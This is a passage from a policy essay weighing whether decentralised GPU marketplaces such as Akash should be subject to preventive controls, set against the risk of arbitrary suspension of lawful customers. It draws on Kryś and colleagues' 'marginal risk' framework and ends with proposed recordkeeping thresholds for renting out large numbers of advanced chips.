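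Petrie and colleagues add a reason for preventing violations in advance. A fine can deter a company from breaking a rule if the damage is limited and the company survives to pay. A fine is much less useful if one violation could do irreversible damage or give the violator so much power that nobody could punish it afterwards.

The best reply is that anyone who can stop dangerous systems can also stop lawful ones, and may be the one who decides which is which. For example, Google suspended Railway, apparently by mistake. SAP suspended Nayara over European sanctions, and Microsoft halted new sales in Russia. A future government could use the same methods against a political critic, and a cloud company could use them against a competitor.

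Supporters can partly answer this with procedural safeguards. A customer should normally get notice, reasons and a quick appeal to someone independent, with an exception for emergencies such as an attack in progress. Dispersed's terms offer much less. But such safeguards can't protect people from a government that ignores its own courts, so it also matters how much power the government has.

### The case for leaving nobody in charge

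Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, also cited by Kryś and colleagues, argue that AI capabilities need to spread widely and that people can't rely on a few central providers. If most work comes to depend on AI, a country or a person without access could lose income and political influence. Models that many people own together might give those without access an alternative.

Greg Osuri, Akash's founder, makes a more practical version of the argument by citing Hetzner's ban on Solana validators. He has a commercial interest in making it, because his company, Overclock Labs, receives money from Akash's community fund.

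Investors have a stake as well. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six of the most prominent startups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research and $43 million for Gensyn. Investors in a network may sincerely believe in its politics, but their claims about freedom need the same checking as their claims about GPU numbers. Large cloud companies have interests too, because they can afford identity checks that would drive a small competitor out of business.

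The reply that I find hardest to answer is that these networks spread control of the software more than they spread the chips.

The largest companies own far more GPUs than any marketplace, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to keep their lead and quickly adopt any decentralised technique that proves useful. Making AI jobs impossible to stop would therefore help small developers a little, help criminals just as much, and leave the largest companies about as powerful as before. Competition law and enforceable contracts address unfair exclusion more directly, as when Nayara obtained a court order against SAP.

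### Judging marketplaces by the risk they add

Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralising AI is good overall, but they see benefits. It could give more people access and let models learn from private data that owners won't hand to a central company, such as conversations or recordings from cars. Hospitals could train a model together while each kept its patients' records on its own computers. Countries could cooperate in the same way without sending data across borders.

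The privacy benefit depends on the data's owners also controlling the machines. A hospital that rented an ordinary GPU from a stranger on Akash would expose its records to that stranger.

Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralised AI by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond what people can already do by other means. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and society can develop good enough defences.

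Akash currently adds very little risk from large training runs, because a developer can find far more chips at an ordinary cloud company. Its computing also adds little risk from small jobs, such as adapting an open model to write malware, because the customer could use a gaming graphics card at home. Akash does give the customer some anonymity, though an exchange may know who bought the tokens.

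That points towards leaving small rentals alone, keeping controls on chip sales, and requiring records from anyone who rents out several hundred advanced chips, whether through a marketplace or not. The answer could change as marketplaces grow or as dangerous models need less computing. A marketplace that could supply one anonymous customer with 760 H100s, the equivalent of BIS's current threshold, would add much more risk than Akash did in 2026, when its renewed contracts covered 88 H100s and H200s.
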